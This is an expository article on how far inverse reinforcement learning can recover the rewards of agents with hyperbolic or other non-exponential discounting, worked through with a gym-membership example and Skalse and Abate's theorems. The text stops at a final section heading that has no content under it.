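# Partial identifiability of rewards in inverse reinforcement learning for agents with non-exponential discounting

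## Inferring preferences from an agent whose preferences change with time

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each thing the agent can do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. A reward function is easy to write for chess but hard to write for a task like cleaning a table, where IRL tries to recover it from demonstrations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, date the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They believe its largest published application is a model of travellers' route preferences, whose developers fitted its 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended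 routes by 16 to 24%.

Even when an agent's behaviour is already on record, inferring its reward function can help predict what it would do under new conditions. Economists make such predictions with dynamic discrete choice, a method closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so its past data offer little evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Economists therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how the same people would buy and trade cars under other tax rates. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the accuracy of the inferred preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, makes a related distinction between using a reward function to imitate a demonstrator, where a wrong one is acceptable if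 the imitation works well, and using it to learn what the demonstrator wants, where it must be right.

The same behaviour usually fits several sets of preferences. How many depends on what the observer assumes about the agent, including how it weighs future rewards. Nearly all work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has assumed exponential discounting, under which a reward loses the same fraction of its weight with every step of delay. Skalse and Abate (2025) dropped that assumption in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They focus mainly on hyperbolic discounting, which many behavioural scientists think describes people better, and under which an agent's preferences can change just because time passes.

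### From rewards to behaviour and back

At each step, the agent is in one of finitely many states and picks one of finitely many actions, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The reward function R assigns a number to each transition from a state s to a next state s′ by an action a. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Stationary policies depend only on the current state, while others also depend on the path so far or the number of steps taken.

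To compare actions, the agent needs to look beyond the next reward. The Q-function does this: Q(s, a) is the expected total of discounted rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and then carries on in some specified way. In the standard theory it carries on optimally, and a perfectly rational agent would always pick the action with the highest Q. Real behaviour is less regular. Rawat and Rust point out that strictly optimal choices would look deterministic, and that economists explain the variation they see by supposing that the agent knows things the observer does not. Computer scientists commonly use Boltzmann choice, also known as softmax:

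P(a in s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′ available in s.

The parameter β determines how strongly the agent favors actions with higher Q-values. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, an agent with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. An observer who knows β can calculate the difference between the two Q-values by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the frequencies and dividing it by β. With β = 1, frequencies of 73% and 27% give a difference of 1.

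A behavioural model is the assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy. In Skalse and Abate's usage, it includes the transition function, the discount function and β, all of which the observer knows. An IRL algorithm inverts the model by searching for a reward function that would have produced the observed policy.

The frequencies in the small example reveal a difference between Q-values and nothing about their level. Suppose that both actions end the run at once, so that each Q-value is simply a reward. Then rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same policy as rewards of 101 and 100, and more observation will not help, since there is no further difference in behaviour to observe. This is partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave it the definition that Skalse and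 Abate take over. Let f be a behavioural model and T a set of transformations, each of which turns one reward function into another. Then f determines R up to T when, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) if and only if R₂ = t(R₁) for some t in T.

The condition cuts both ways. No transformation in T ever shows up in behaviour, and any two reward functions that behaviour fails to separate are linked by a transformation in T. In the example, T consists of adding one constant to both rewards. (With several states and several steps T is larger, and its exact extent is the subject of the next section.)

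Whether the ambiguity does any harm depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues represent the intended use with a second function, g, which might return the best policy in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), because g then gives the same answer for every candidate reward the algorithm might choose. In the one-step example, adding 100 to both rewards is harmless because it doesn't change which action is better.

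### Discount functions

A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward that lies t steps ahead. Skalse and Abate allow any function with values between 0 and 1 and with d(0) = 1, so that an immediate reward counts in full. A run that yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth r₀ + d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + … at its start. They single out three forms:

- exponential discounting, d(t) = γ^t
- hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)
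- bounded planning, d(t) = 1 up to a horizon n and 0 beyond it

| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.091 |
| Bounded planning, n = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The exponential and hyperbolic rows match for one step and then diverge. By the tenth step, the hyperbolic weight is about ninety times the exponential weight.

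For γ below 1, the exponential weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), so even an endless stream of rewards has a finite value. The hyperbolic weights with k = 1 are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and they decline so slowly that their sum is infinite. An agent with these weights would assign infinite value both to one unit of reward per step for ever and to two, so it could not rank them. Requiring the weights to have a finite sum would exclude the discount function that Skalse and Abate care most about, so they restrict the environment instead. Most of their results concern episodic environments, in which every run ends within some fixed number of steps H, wherever it starts and whatever the agent does. All values are then finite under any discount function. No run can visit a state twice in such an environment, since an agent that could return to a state might keep doing so past any limit.

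Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, instead keep endless environments and assume that expected rewards shrink fast enough for their discounted total to converge. They also mention a modified hyperbolic function that raises the denominator, 1 + kt, to a power slightly above one, which makes the sum of the weights finite.

### The gym

Skalse and Abate use a small example to show how preferences can shift. An agent can buy a gym membership or go home. If it buys, it can then exercise or go home, and if it exercises, it then enjoys the benefits. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. The agent discounts hyperbolically with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), so the weights for the first three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

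At the start, the full plan of buying, exercising and enjoying is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. This is better than going home, which is worth 0, or buying a membership and then going home, which is worth −1. After buying the membership, the agent evaluates its options again. Exercise is now immediate and counts in full, while the benefits are one step away and count for half, so continuing is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to go home, even though it has learned nothing new and its reward function hasn't changed.

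The agent's trade-off between the effort and the benefits has changed. At the start, it gives the benefits two thirds of the weight it gives the effort (1/3 against 1/2). One step later, it gives them only half. An exponential discounter cannot buy because it plans to exercise and then prefer not to. For it, the full plan is worth −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ) at the start, and exercising is worth −16 + 30γ after the purchase. If the first expression is positive, the second must be positive too. With γ = 0.9 the values are 8.9 and 11, so the agent buys and exercises. With γ = 0.5 the full plan is worth −1.5, so the agent never buys.

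### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

The gym example illustrates a general result. A discount function is temporally consistent if a preference between two streams of rewards never reverses or disappears when both streams move the same number of steps further away. Among discount functions that depend solely on delay, only exponential ones have this property. Robert Strotz proved this for continuous time in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), and Lattimore and Hutter proved a version for agents that act in discrete steps.

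An agent choosing between a reward x now and a reward y one step later prefers to wait if x < d(1)y. If both rewards are delayed by n more steps, it prefers the later one if x < y · d(n + 1)/d(n). These preferences agree for every x and y only if d(n + 1)/d(n) = d(1). If this holds for every n, then d(n) = d(1)^n, which is exponential discounting. Conversely, under exponential discounting, delaying all rewards by n steps multiplies every value by γ^n, which leaves their ranking unchanged. For the hyperbolic function in the gym example, the ratio d(n + 1)/d(n) is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, rising towards 1.

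Skalse and Abate state the result for every γ from 0 to 1, but their definition rules out γ = 0. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the present step, so even if it strictly prefers one stream to another, it becomes indifferent between them once both lie in the future.

An agent can discount non-exponentially and still have consistent preferences if its weights depend on more than delay. Strotz gives two reasons for looking forward to champagne on 26 September, that the date is a certain distance away and that it is his birthday. Only the first kind of weight shifts as the day approaches. Lattimore and Hutter let the weights vary with the agent's age and find that the agent is consistent exactly when, at each age, its weights on present and future rewards are proportional to the weights it initially gave those rewards. An agent that values all rewards equally up to a fixed date and ignores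 everything afterwards is therefore consistent, although it does not discount exponentially. A bounded planner is inconsistent because its horizon moves forward with it.

### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

When an agent's preferences change with time, "the best policy" can mean more than one thing. In the gym example, exercising is the best choice under the agent's initial preferences but the worst under the preferences it has when it is time to exercise. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of policy that resolve this conflict in different ways.

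A resolute agent follows a policy that is optimal under the preferences it had at the start. After n steps, it still gives a reward t steps ahead the weight d(n + t), the same weight that reward had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises.

At every step, a naive agent measures delays from the present, works out the best plan, and takes the first action of that plan. It does not foresee that it will plan again at the next step. It buys the membership because it plans to exercise, but then goes home without exercising. By its original preferences, this outcome is worth −1, less than if it had never bought the membership.

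A sophisticated agent also discounts from the present moment at each step, but it values each action by what it will actually do afterwards. It foresees that it would go home after buying a membership, so buying is worth −1 and it goes home without buying one.

Naive planning can do much worse than waste a membership fee. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can either collect a reward or wait, where the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent plans over two steps, the present one and the next, and weights them equally. At every step it prefers to wait and collect the larger reward next time, so it waits for ever and collects nothing. (In an episodic environment the postponing would at least have to stop.)

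All three agents have forerunners. Strotz's "spendthrift", who replans without recognising the inconsistency, corresponds to the naive agent, and his strategy of "consistent planning", which chooses the best plan among those one will actually follow, corresponds to the sophisticated agent. His other remedy, precommitment, gets the resolute agent's result by removing the later choice, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. A resolute agent keeps to the plan even when free to abandon it. Strotz thought it irrational to obey a plan just because it had once been optimal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes philosophers, among them Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, who hold that reason sometimes requires this. The three labels were already current in experimental economics and appear in the title of Hey and Lotito's *Naive, resolute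 or sophisticated?* Skalse and Abate leave open which of the agents most resembles a human being and analyse each in turn.

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1 shows that under exponential discounting, the resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are all the same as the optimal policies. Restarting the discounting at a later time multiplies the values of all plans by the same factor, so naive and resolute agents rank plans the same way. Sophisticated policies are also optimal, by the standard result that an exponentially discounted policy is optimal overall if it takes the best available action in every state, given its own later behaviour.

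With other discount functions the three kinds of policy can differ, but every episodic environment has a deterministic policy of each kind. For the sophisticated agent, the proof works backwards. When only one step remains, the agent takes the action with the highest reward. This determines the values of all actions one step earlier, and so on back to the start. If runs are certain to end but have no fixed maximum length, there is no last step from which to start this argument. Skalse and Abate show that a stationary sophisticated policy still exists in this case, though it may have to randomise. In their example, the agent can set off on a 30-step walk to a reward of 100, which is worth about 3.3 at the outset, or take a reward of 1 and very probably face the same choice again two steps later. The walk is better if the agent expects to take the 1 every time, but taking the 1 first is better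 if it expects to set off at the next opportunity. An agent that keeps count can be sophisticated here without randomising, by setting off on every thirty-fourth visit and taking the 1 on all the others. Skalse and Abate overlook such policies, so their claim that every sophisticated policy must randomise in this environment is too strong.

In an episodic environment, naive and sophisticated agents can always use a stationary policy, but a resolute agent sometimes cannot. Skalse and Abate show this with a second example. In a certain state, the agent can take a reward of 2 at once or a reward of 3 one step later, and it discounts with d(t) = 1/(1 + t). If the run begins in that state, the rewards are worth 2 and 3/2, so the agent takes the 2. If the run begins two steps earlier, the rewards come two and three steps after the start and are worth 2/3 and 3/4, so the agent waits for the 3. To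 predict what a resolute agent will do, an observer has to know both its state and how much time has passed since the run began.

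## What behaviour reveals about the reward, and what it leaves open

For agents that discount exponentially and follow the Boltzmann rule, researchers know exactly how much of the reward function behaviour leaves open. The answer rests on potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) as a way to change a reward function without changing the optimal policy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with a potential of 0 for the end of the run. The new reward function is

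R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. The gain γΦ(s′) on entering s′ cancels the loss Φ(s′) on leaving it, because the loss comes one step later and is discounted by another factor of γ. Only the loss for the first state remains, so Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of every action in a state changes by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best action without some knowledge of the environment.

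The gym example has three states: start, member (after buying) and fit (after exercising). Suppose the agent discounts exponentially with γ = 1/2, and the potential is 36 at fit and 0 at the other two states. Exercising leads into fit, so its reward rises by 36/2, from −16 to 2. Enjoying the benefits leads out of fit, so its reward falls by 36, from 30 to −6. Exercising was worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 in total and is now worth 2 − 6/2 = −1. The observer therefore cannot distinguish an agent that hates exercise and loves its benefits from one that mildly likes exercise and dislikes what follows.

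Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann policy determines R up to potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible next states while keeping the expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, the agent would choose it equally often whether the rewards were 2 and 0 or 1 and 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same result for a closely related model, but without S′-redistribution, because rewards in that model depend only on the state and the action.

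The noise in Boltzmann choice helps the observer infer how much better one action is than another. An agent that always took the best action would reveal only which action is best. If such an agent went home from the gym, and the observer knew that exercising had a reward of −16, any reward below 32 for the benefits would fit. The observer could infer the exact value, 30, from a Boltzmann agent's choice frequencies. This assumes that the observer knows β. Otherwise the scale of the rewards is also undetermined, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged.

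### Q-functions for naive and sophisticated agents

To extend these results, Skalse and Abate first need a Q-function for each kind of agent. A naive agent values an action by the best plan that starts with it, judged from the present:

Qᴺ(s, a) is the expected sum of R(s, a, s′) and the best total reward obtainable from s′ onwards, with the rewards in that total weighted by d(1), d(2), d(3) and so on.

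Under the gym example's original hyperbolic discounting, the Q-values are 1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for going home. A Boltzmann-naive agent with β = 1 therefore buys 73% of the time and, once it has bought, exercises 27% of the time.

The sophisticated Q-function, Qˢ, uses the same weights but replaces the best plan with what the agent will do later. Buying is then worth −1, because the agent expects to go home afterwards. This definition needs a single prediction of later behaviour, which may not exist when options are tied. In Skalse and Abate's Crossroads example, an agent can leave at once with a reward of 1/2 or walk on to a crossing, where it can take a reward of 1 immediately or a reward of 2 one step later. With weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the two rewards are worth the same to the agent at the crossing. From the start, however, they are worth 1/2 and 2/3, so the value of walking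 on depends on how the agent will break the tie.

An agent that would take the 1 at the crossing, and so leaves at once, is sophisticated, and so is one that walks on and waits for the 2. An even mix of these two policies is not sophisticated, because it leaves half the time for 1/2 even though walking on is then worth 7/12. Skalse and Abate require the agent to split its choices evenly between tied actions. Every episodic environment has exactly one sophisticated policy that does this, so Qˢ is well defined, and here walking on is worth 7/12. However, this rule makes Qˢ jump at the tie. Walking on is worth 0.505 if the immediate reward at the crossing is 1.01, and 0.667 if it is 0.99.

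The Boltzmann-sophisticated agent chooses noisily but predicts that its later selves will choose without noise. With β = 1, it will exercise 27% of the time after buying. Viewed from the start, exercising and enjoying the benefits are together worth 2, so buying is worth about −1 + 0.27 × 2 = −0.46. The agent instead values buying at −1, as if it would never exercise, and buys 27% of the time. An agent that foresaw its own noise would buy 39% of the time. The ordinary Boltzmann model also ignores later noise, since it assumes optimal behaviour after the present step.

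### Which rewards produce the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate's main results carry the exponential theorem over to both agents. They say that two reward functions differ by naive potential shaping if some potential Φ satisfies

Q₂ᴺ(s, a) = Q₁ᴺ(s, a) − Φ(s) for every state s and action a,

and they define sophisticated potential shaping in the same way with Qˢ. Since Q-values depend only on expected rewards, these definitions already include redistribution. (A footnote calls the corresponding definition for exponential discounting equivalent to the 1999 formula, but that is true only if one adds redistribution to the formula.)

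Theorem 6 states that in any episodic environment, the Boltzmann-sophisticated policy determines R up to sophisticated potential shaping. Theorem 7 states the same for the Boltzmann-naive policy and naive potential shaping. Both follow from a fact about the Boltzmann rule: two sets of Q-values give the same probabilities exactly when they differ by a constant. If every Q-value in a state rises by c, the factor exp(βc) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Conversely, if the probabilities match, then for each action

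Q₂(s, a) − Q₁(s, a) = (1/β) log [Σ exp(βQ₂(s, a′)) / Σ exp(βQ₁(s, a′))].

The right-hand side sums over all actions in s, so it does not depend on the action a on the left. If we write it as −Φ(s), the two reward functions satisfy the definition of shaping.

The theorems so far do little more than restate the definitions, and they would be of little interest if only a few potentials corresponded to actual reward functions. Theorem 5 rules this out by showing that, for every reward function R₁ and every potential Φ, there is a reward function that differs from R₁ by naive potential shaping with Φ, and another that differs by sophisticated potential shaping with Φ.

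The proof builds the new reward function backwards from the end of the run. Sort the states by the largest number of steps that can remain. In a state where every action ends the run, the Q-value is just the reward, so subtracting Φ(s) from each reward is enough. Now take a state where at most two steps remain. All its successors already have their new rewards, so one can calculate the value of continuing from each of them. Choose the immediate reward that makes up the difference:

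R₂(s, a, s′) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) − the expected value of continuing under R₂.

Adding this reward to the value of continuing gives Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s), as required. The same argument then works for states with three steps remaining, and so on back to the start. It works for any discount function because the correction always applies to the immediate reward, which has weight 1.

The naive agent evaluates continuing by the best plan under the new rewards, while the sophisticated agent evaluates it by its own later behaviour. That behaviour is the same under both reward functions, because subtracting a constant in each later state changes neither the best actions nor the ties.

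The formula in Skalse and Abate's preprint has a plus sign in front of the value of continuing, but the gym example shows that it must be a minus. With a potential of 36 on fit, the new reward for enjoying the benefits is −6, so continuing after exercise is worth −6/2 = −3. Subtracting this value gives exercise a reward of −1 + 3 = 2 and the required Q-value of 2 − 3 = −1, whereas adding it would give a reward of −4 and a Q-value of −7. The minus sign also follows from the equation just above the formula. The version in the AAAI proceedings has no appendix, so it contains neither the proof nor the error.

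### Other rewards for the gym

The last step of the construction is to set the reward for buying. The naive agent's Q-value for buying must stay at 1. Under the new rewards, the plan to exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth 2/2 − 6/3 = −1 when evaluated at the start. Going home after the purchase is worth 0, so the agent now plans to do that instead. What follows the purchase therefore adds 0 to the Q-value, and the reward for buying must be 1.

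So rewards of 1 for buying, 2 for exercising and −6 for enjoying the benefits produce exactly the same Boltzmann-naive behaviour as −1, −16 and 30. The agent's plan is different, however. With the original rewards, it buys because it intends to exercise. With the new ones, it buys because it likes buying, and it never intends to exercise. Yet both agents buy 73% of the time and then exercise 27% of the time (with β = 1), and no amount of further observation in this environment would separate them. (They can separate under another discount function, which is the subject of the next section.)

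For the sophisticated agent, the reward for buying has to stay at −1. This agent expects to go home after the purchase under both reward functions, so the value of buying equals the reward for buying. Raising that reward to 1 would increase the frequency of buying from 27% to 73%, which the observer would notice.

The table shows the results for several potentials on fit, with the other two potentials at 0. Going home always has a reward of 0. The exponential agent has γ = 1/2.

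| Potential on fit | Enjoy | Exercise | Buy, exponential | Buy, naive | Buy, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −16 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 12 | 18 | −10 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 24 | 6 | −4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 36 | −6 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Each column for buying belongs to a different agent, and within each column all four rows produce the same behaviour.

### Why there is no simple formula

Under exponential discounting, the change to a step's reward depends only on the potentials of the two states that the step connects. This is not true in the naive column of the table. Buying leads from start to member, which both have a potential of 0, but its reward still changes with the potential of fit.

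This is because the gains and losses no longer cancel. A potential Φ on the fit state adds Φ/2 to the reward for exercising, which has a weight of 1/2 when viewed from the start, so the plan gains Φ/4. It also subtracts Φ from the reward for enjoying the benefits, which has a weight of 1/3, so the plan loses Φ/3. The plan's value therefore falls by Φ/12, and the reward for buying must rise by Φ/12 to compensate. With exponential discounting, the later weight would be 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the gain and loss would cancel.

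This correction applies only while the agent still plans to exercise. Judged from the start, that plan was originally worth 2 from member onwards, so at Φ = 24 it is worth 0, the same as going home. Above Φ = 24, the agent plans to go home, and making exercise less attractive no longer changes the value of buying. The reward for buying is therefore −1 + min(2, Φ/12). A general formula would have to include the potentials of later states, the agent's best plan and the point at which that plan changes, all of which depend on the original rewards and the environment.

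For the sophisticated agent, the correction depends on what the agent will do later. In the gym example, it goes home after buying, so the potential of fit does not affect the reward for buying. If the benefits had an original reward of 40, exercising would be worth −16 + 40/2 = 4 to the agent when it reached the gym, and it would follow through. The reward for buying would then have to rise by Φ/12 for every value of Φ, however large.

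Skalse and Abate trace the difference to the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for optimal Q-values. An exponential discounter can calculate an action's value as the immediate reward plus γ times the value it will assign to the next state on arrival. A non-exponential discounter will weight the rewards from the next state onward by d(0), d(1), d(2) and so on once it gets there, but its present choice requires weighting those same rewards by d(1), d(2), d(3) and so on. The second set of weights is not a constant multiple of the first, so the calculation has to cover the whole plan.

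### How much remains ambiguous

The behaviour of a naive or sophisticated agent reveals no less about its rewards than an exponential discounter's does. The gym has five rewards: two for going home and one each for buying, exercising and enjoying the benefits. Behaviour reveals two numbers, the difference between the Q-values of the two actions at start and the same difference at member. The other three dimensions are free, one for each state, whether the agent is exponential, naive or sophisticated. Skalse and Abate stress in their abstract that inverse reinforcement learning still cannot recover enough about a non-exponential discounter's reward function to identify the correct optimal policy.

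The amount of ambiguity is also the same in general, but the discount function changes which reward functions are confused with one another. Once R₁ and Φ are fixed, the backward construction determines the expected reward of every action, so each potential gives exactly one reward function, apart from redistribution. In exponential shaping, a given potential makes the same change to every R₁, and one can write down that change without knowing the environment. In naive and sophisticated shaping, the change depends on both R₁ and the environment.

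### Resolute agents can reveal more

A resolute agent discounts from the start of the run, so its Q-function must include the time t:

Qᴿ(s, t, a) = expected value of [d(t)R(s, a, s′) + the best total obtainable from s′ onwards, with weights d(t + 1), d(t + 2) and so on].

Both the preprint and the AAAI version omit the weight d(t) on the immediate reward, but Skalse and Abate's example of a resolute agent without a stationary policy requires it. An agent that arrives after two steps should wait, because the immediate reward of 2 has a discounted value of 2/3 and waiting has a value of 3/4. Without the weight, the agent would compare 2 with 3/4 and take the immediate reward.

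Under the Boltzmann rule, two reward functions still produce the same resolute behaviour exactly when their Q-values differ by some Φ(s, t) that is the same for all actions. But the backward construction fails. If the agent can be in a state at several different times, the construction may require a different immediate reward at each time, even though R has to be the same at all of them. Some potentials therefore have no matching reward function. Skalse and Abate do not determine which potentials have one, so they have no counterpart to Theorems 6 and 7 for resolute agents.

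A small calculation shows that this gap can work in the observer's favour. Suppose a state u has only one action, which leads to v. At v, the agent can leave with a reward r, or take a reward p and then a reward q one step later. Some runs start at u and others at v, and the agent discounts with weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3. When a run starts at v, the advantage of continuing over leaving is

p − r + q/2.

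When a run starts at u, the agent reaches v at time 1, and the advantage is (p − r)/2 + q/3. The observer knows the discount function and can divide by d(1) = 1/2 to get

p − r + 2q/3.

The second number exceeds the first by q/6, so the two determine q and therefore p − r. A naive or sophisticated agent behaves the same way at v however it got there, and reveals only the first number. If r = 0, for instance, its behaviour is the same for (p, q) = (−16, 30) and (p, q) = (2, −6), because the first number is −1 in both cases. A resolute agent arriving from u usually continues in the first case, where the second number is 4, and usually leaves in the second, where it is −2. This environment has four rewards (r, p, q and the reward for the step from u). Resolute behaviour leaves two dimensions free, instead of the three left free by naive or sophisticated behaviour.

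The extra information comes from seeing the same state at different times. If all the runs started at u, the agent would reach v only at time 1, and the observer would again have a single number. The discounting must also be non-exponential, because under exponential discounting both numbers would equal p − r + γq.

Finally, it depends on the assumption that rewards do not change over time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow a separate reward function for each step. So does *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which notes that ambiguity can then arise at every time step. In the example, q could take one value in runs from u and another in runs from v, and the comparison would no longer determine either. The 2025 paper reduces the ambiguity by favouring reward functions that change as few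 times as possible. Skalse and Abate's reward function is the extreme case because it never changes, but it is still unknown how much this lets an observer learn from resolute agents in general.

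## Why the inferred reward fails under a different discount function

All the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour predict the same behaviour under the agent's own discount function, but their predictions can differ under another one. Suppose an agent with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) can take a reward of 10 now, which ends the run, or wait two steps for a reward of 9. The later reward is weighted by 1/3, so it is worth 3, which is 7 less than the immediate one. If the rewards were 20 and 39, the later one would be worth 13, again 7 less. A Boltzmann agent's choice frequencies depend only on this difference. With β = 0.1, it takes the immediate reward 67% of the time in both cases, so more data will not show which pair is the true one.

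Now suppose the observer wants to know the best choice for an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, who gives a weight of 0.81 to a reward two steps ahead. With the first pair, the later reward is worth 7.29, so taking the 10 is better, but with the second pair it is worth 31.59, so waiting is better than taking the 20.

### Any difference within the horizon is enough

Skalse and Abate generalise this example in their Theorem 8. Let f and g each be one of the three Boltzmann models (resolute, naive or sophisticated), and let d₁ and d₂ be two discount functions that differ for at least one delay t ≤ |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. No run visits a state twice, so this is the longest delay at which a reward can arrive. The theorem states that there is an episodic environment in which every reward function R₁ has a partner R₂ such that

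f(R₁) = f(R₂) under d₁, but g(R₁) ≠ g(R₂) under d₂.

An observer who sees only the behaviour under d₁ therefore cannot infer the behaviour under d₂. By the second half of the theorem, if d₁(t) differs from γ^t for some delay within the same limit, R₂ can be chosen so that R₁ and R₂ have different optimal policies under γ.

The proof uses an environment like the one above. In the first state, one action leads into a corridor of states, and all the others end the run. The agent has nothing more to decide once it is in the corridor. To construct R₂, add x to the rewards for ending the run at once and x/d₁(t) to the reward t steps later. Under d₁, both options gain exactly x. Under d₂, ending the run still gains x, but the corridor gains x · d₂(t)/d₁(t), which is a different amount. In the example, d₁(2) = 1/3, so the later reward rises by 3x:

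| x | Reward now | Reward after two steps | Advantage of taking it now, d(t) = 1/(1 + t) | Advantage of taking it now, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 7 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 20 | 39 | 7 | −11.59 |

Any x other than 0 changes how often a Boltzmann agent with γ = 0.9 takes the immediate reward. The best choice changes once x exceeds about 1.9. If waiting had been best under the original rewards, a sufficiently negative x would have made the immediate reward the best choice, so the construction works whatever the true rewards are. It also works for all three kinds of agent, because the only real choice comes at the start, where they all agree.

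The printed proof has a small gap because it divides by d₁(t), which is 0 for a bounded planner beyond its horizon. In that case, one can change only the later reward, since the agent gives it no weight.

Theorem 8 shows that a misleading reward function exists among those that fit. Which one an algorithm returns depends on its rule for choosing between them, and that rule helps only if it reflects something true about the agent. In the example, an algorithm that minimizes the sum of squared rewards would return 6.3 now and −2.1 later. Under γ = 0.9, these rewards lead to the right choice if the true rewards are 10 and 9, but the wrong one if they are 20 and 39.

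### A difference at the first step matters almost everywhere

Theorem 8 guarantees only that the inference fails in some environment, and a long corridor with a single choice may seem contrived. Theorem 9 covers nearly every episodic environment. A state is controllable if it is not the end of the run and some earlier state has two actions that lead to it with different probabilities. An environment is non-trivial if it has at least one controllable state. The gym is non-trivial because buying leads to the member state and going home does not. In a trivial environment, actions affect only the immediate reward, so the best choice is the same under every discount function.

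The theorem states that in any non-trivial episodic environment, every R₁ has a misleading partner R₂ unless d₁(1) = d₂(1). Likewise, R₂ can have a different optimal policy under γ unless d₁(1) = γ. The theorem assumes much less about the environment than Theorem 8 does, but more about the discount functions, which must differ at a delay of one step.

In the proof, Skalse and Abate choose a controllable state that the agent cannot reach from any other controllable state. They add x to every reward for entering it and subtract x/d₁(1) from every reward for leaving it. The agent leaves one step after entering, so under d₁ it values the loss at d₁(1) · x/d₁(1) = x when deciding whether to enter, which cancels the gain. Under d₂, the net change is x(1 − d₂(1)/d₁(1)), which is not 0 if d₁(1) and d₂(1) differ. Since some actions are more likely than others to lead into the state, a large enough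 change makes a different action best.

The choice of state matters because the gain and the loss may not cancel when evaluated from earlier time steps. No earlier action affects whether the agent reaches a point from which it could enter the chosen state, so any leftover change affects the value of all earlier actions equally.

In the gym, the chosen state is member. With x = 20, the reward for buying rises from −1 to 19, while the rewards for exercising and for going home after the purchase fall by 40, to −56 and −40. The reward for enjoying the benefits stays at 30. The hyperbolic agent behaves as before:

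- After the purchase, exercising is worth −56 + 30/2 = −41, still 1 less than going home.
- At the start, a naive agent values buying at 19 − 56/2 + 30/3 = 1, as it did with the original rewards.
- A sophisticated agent expects to go home after buying, so it values buying at 19 − 40/2 = −1, also as before.

Under γ = 0.9, however, buying was originally worth 8.9 and is now worth 19 + 0.9 × (−56 + 27) = −7.1, so the best policy changes from buying and exercising to going home immediately.

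The two sets of gym rewards from the previous section produce the same Boltzmann-naive behaviour but different optimal behaviour under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. The first set gives −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for enjoying the benefits, and the second gives 1, 2 and −6. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11 with the first set and 2 − 5.4 = −3.4 with the second, while going home is worth 0 with either. It is therefore best to buy a membership and use it with the first set, but to buy one and never use it with the second.

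Theorem 9 does not apply to γ = 1/2, because the hyperbolic agent also gives the next step a weight of 1/2. The two sets of rewards still disagree about buying, which is worth −1 with the first set and 1 with the second, although exercising after the purchase is worth −1 in both. They disagree because the naive agent plans two steps ahead, where the hyperbolic weight is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4. A sophisticated agent with the original gym rewards expects to go home after buying, so its decision to buy involves only the weights 1 and 1/2, which are the same under both discount functions. All the reward functions that fit its behaviour lead to the same best policy under γ = 1/2. When the discount functions give the next step the same weight, the result can therefore depend on the environment and the agent.

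### What has to change for the inference to fail

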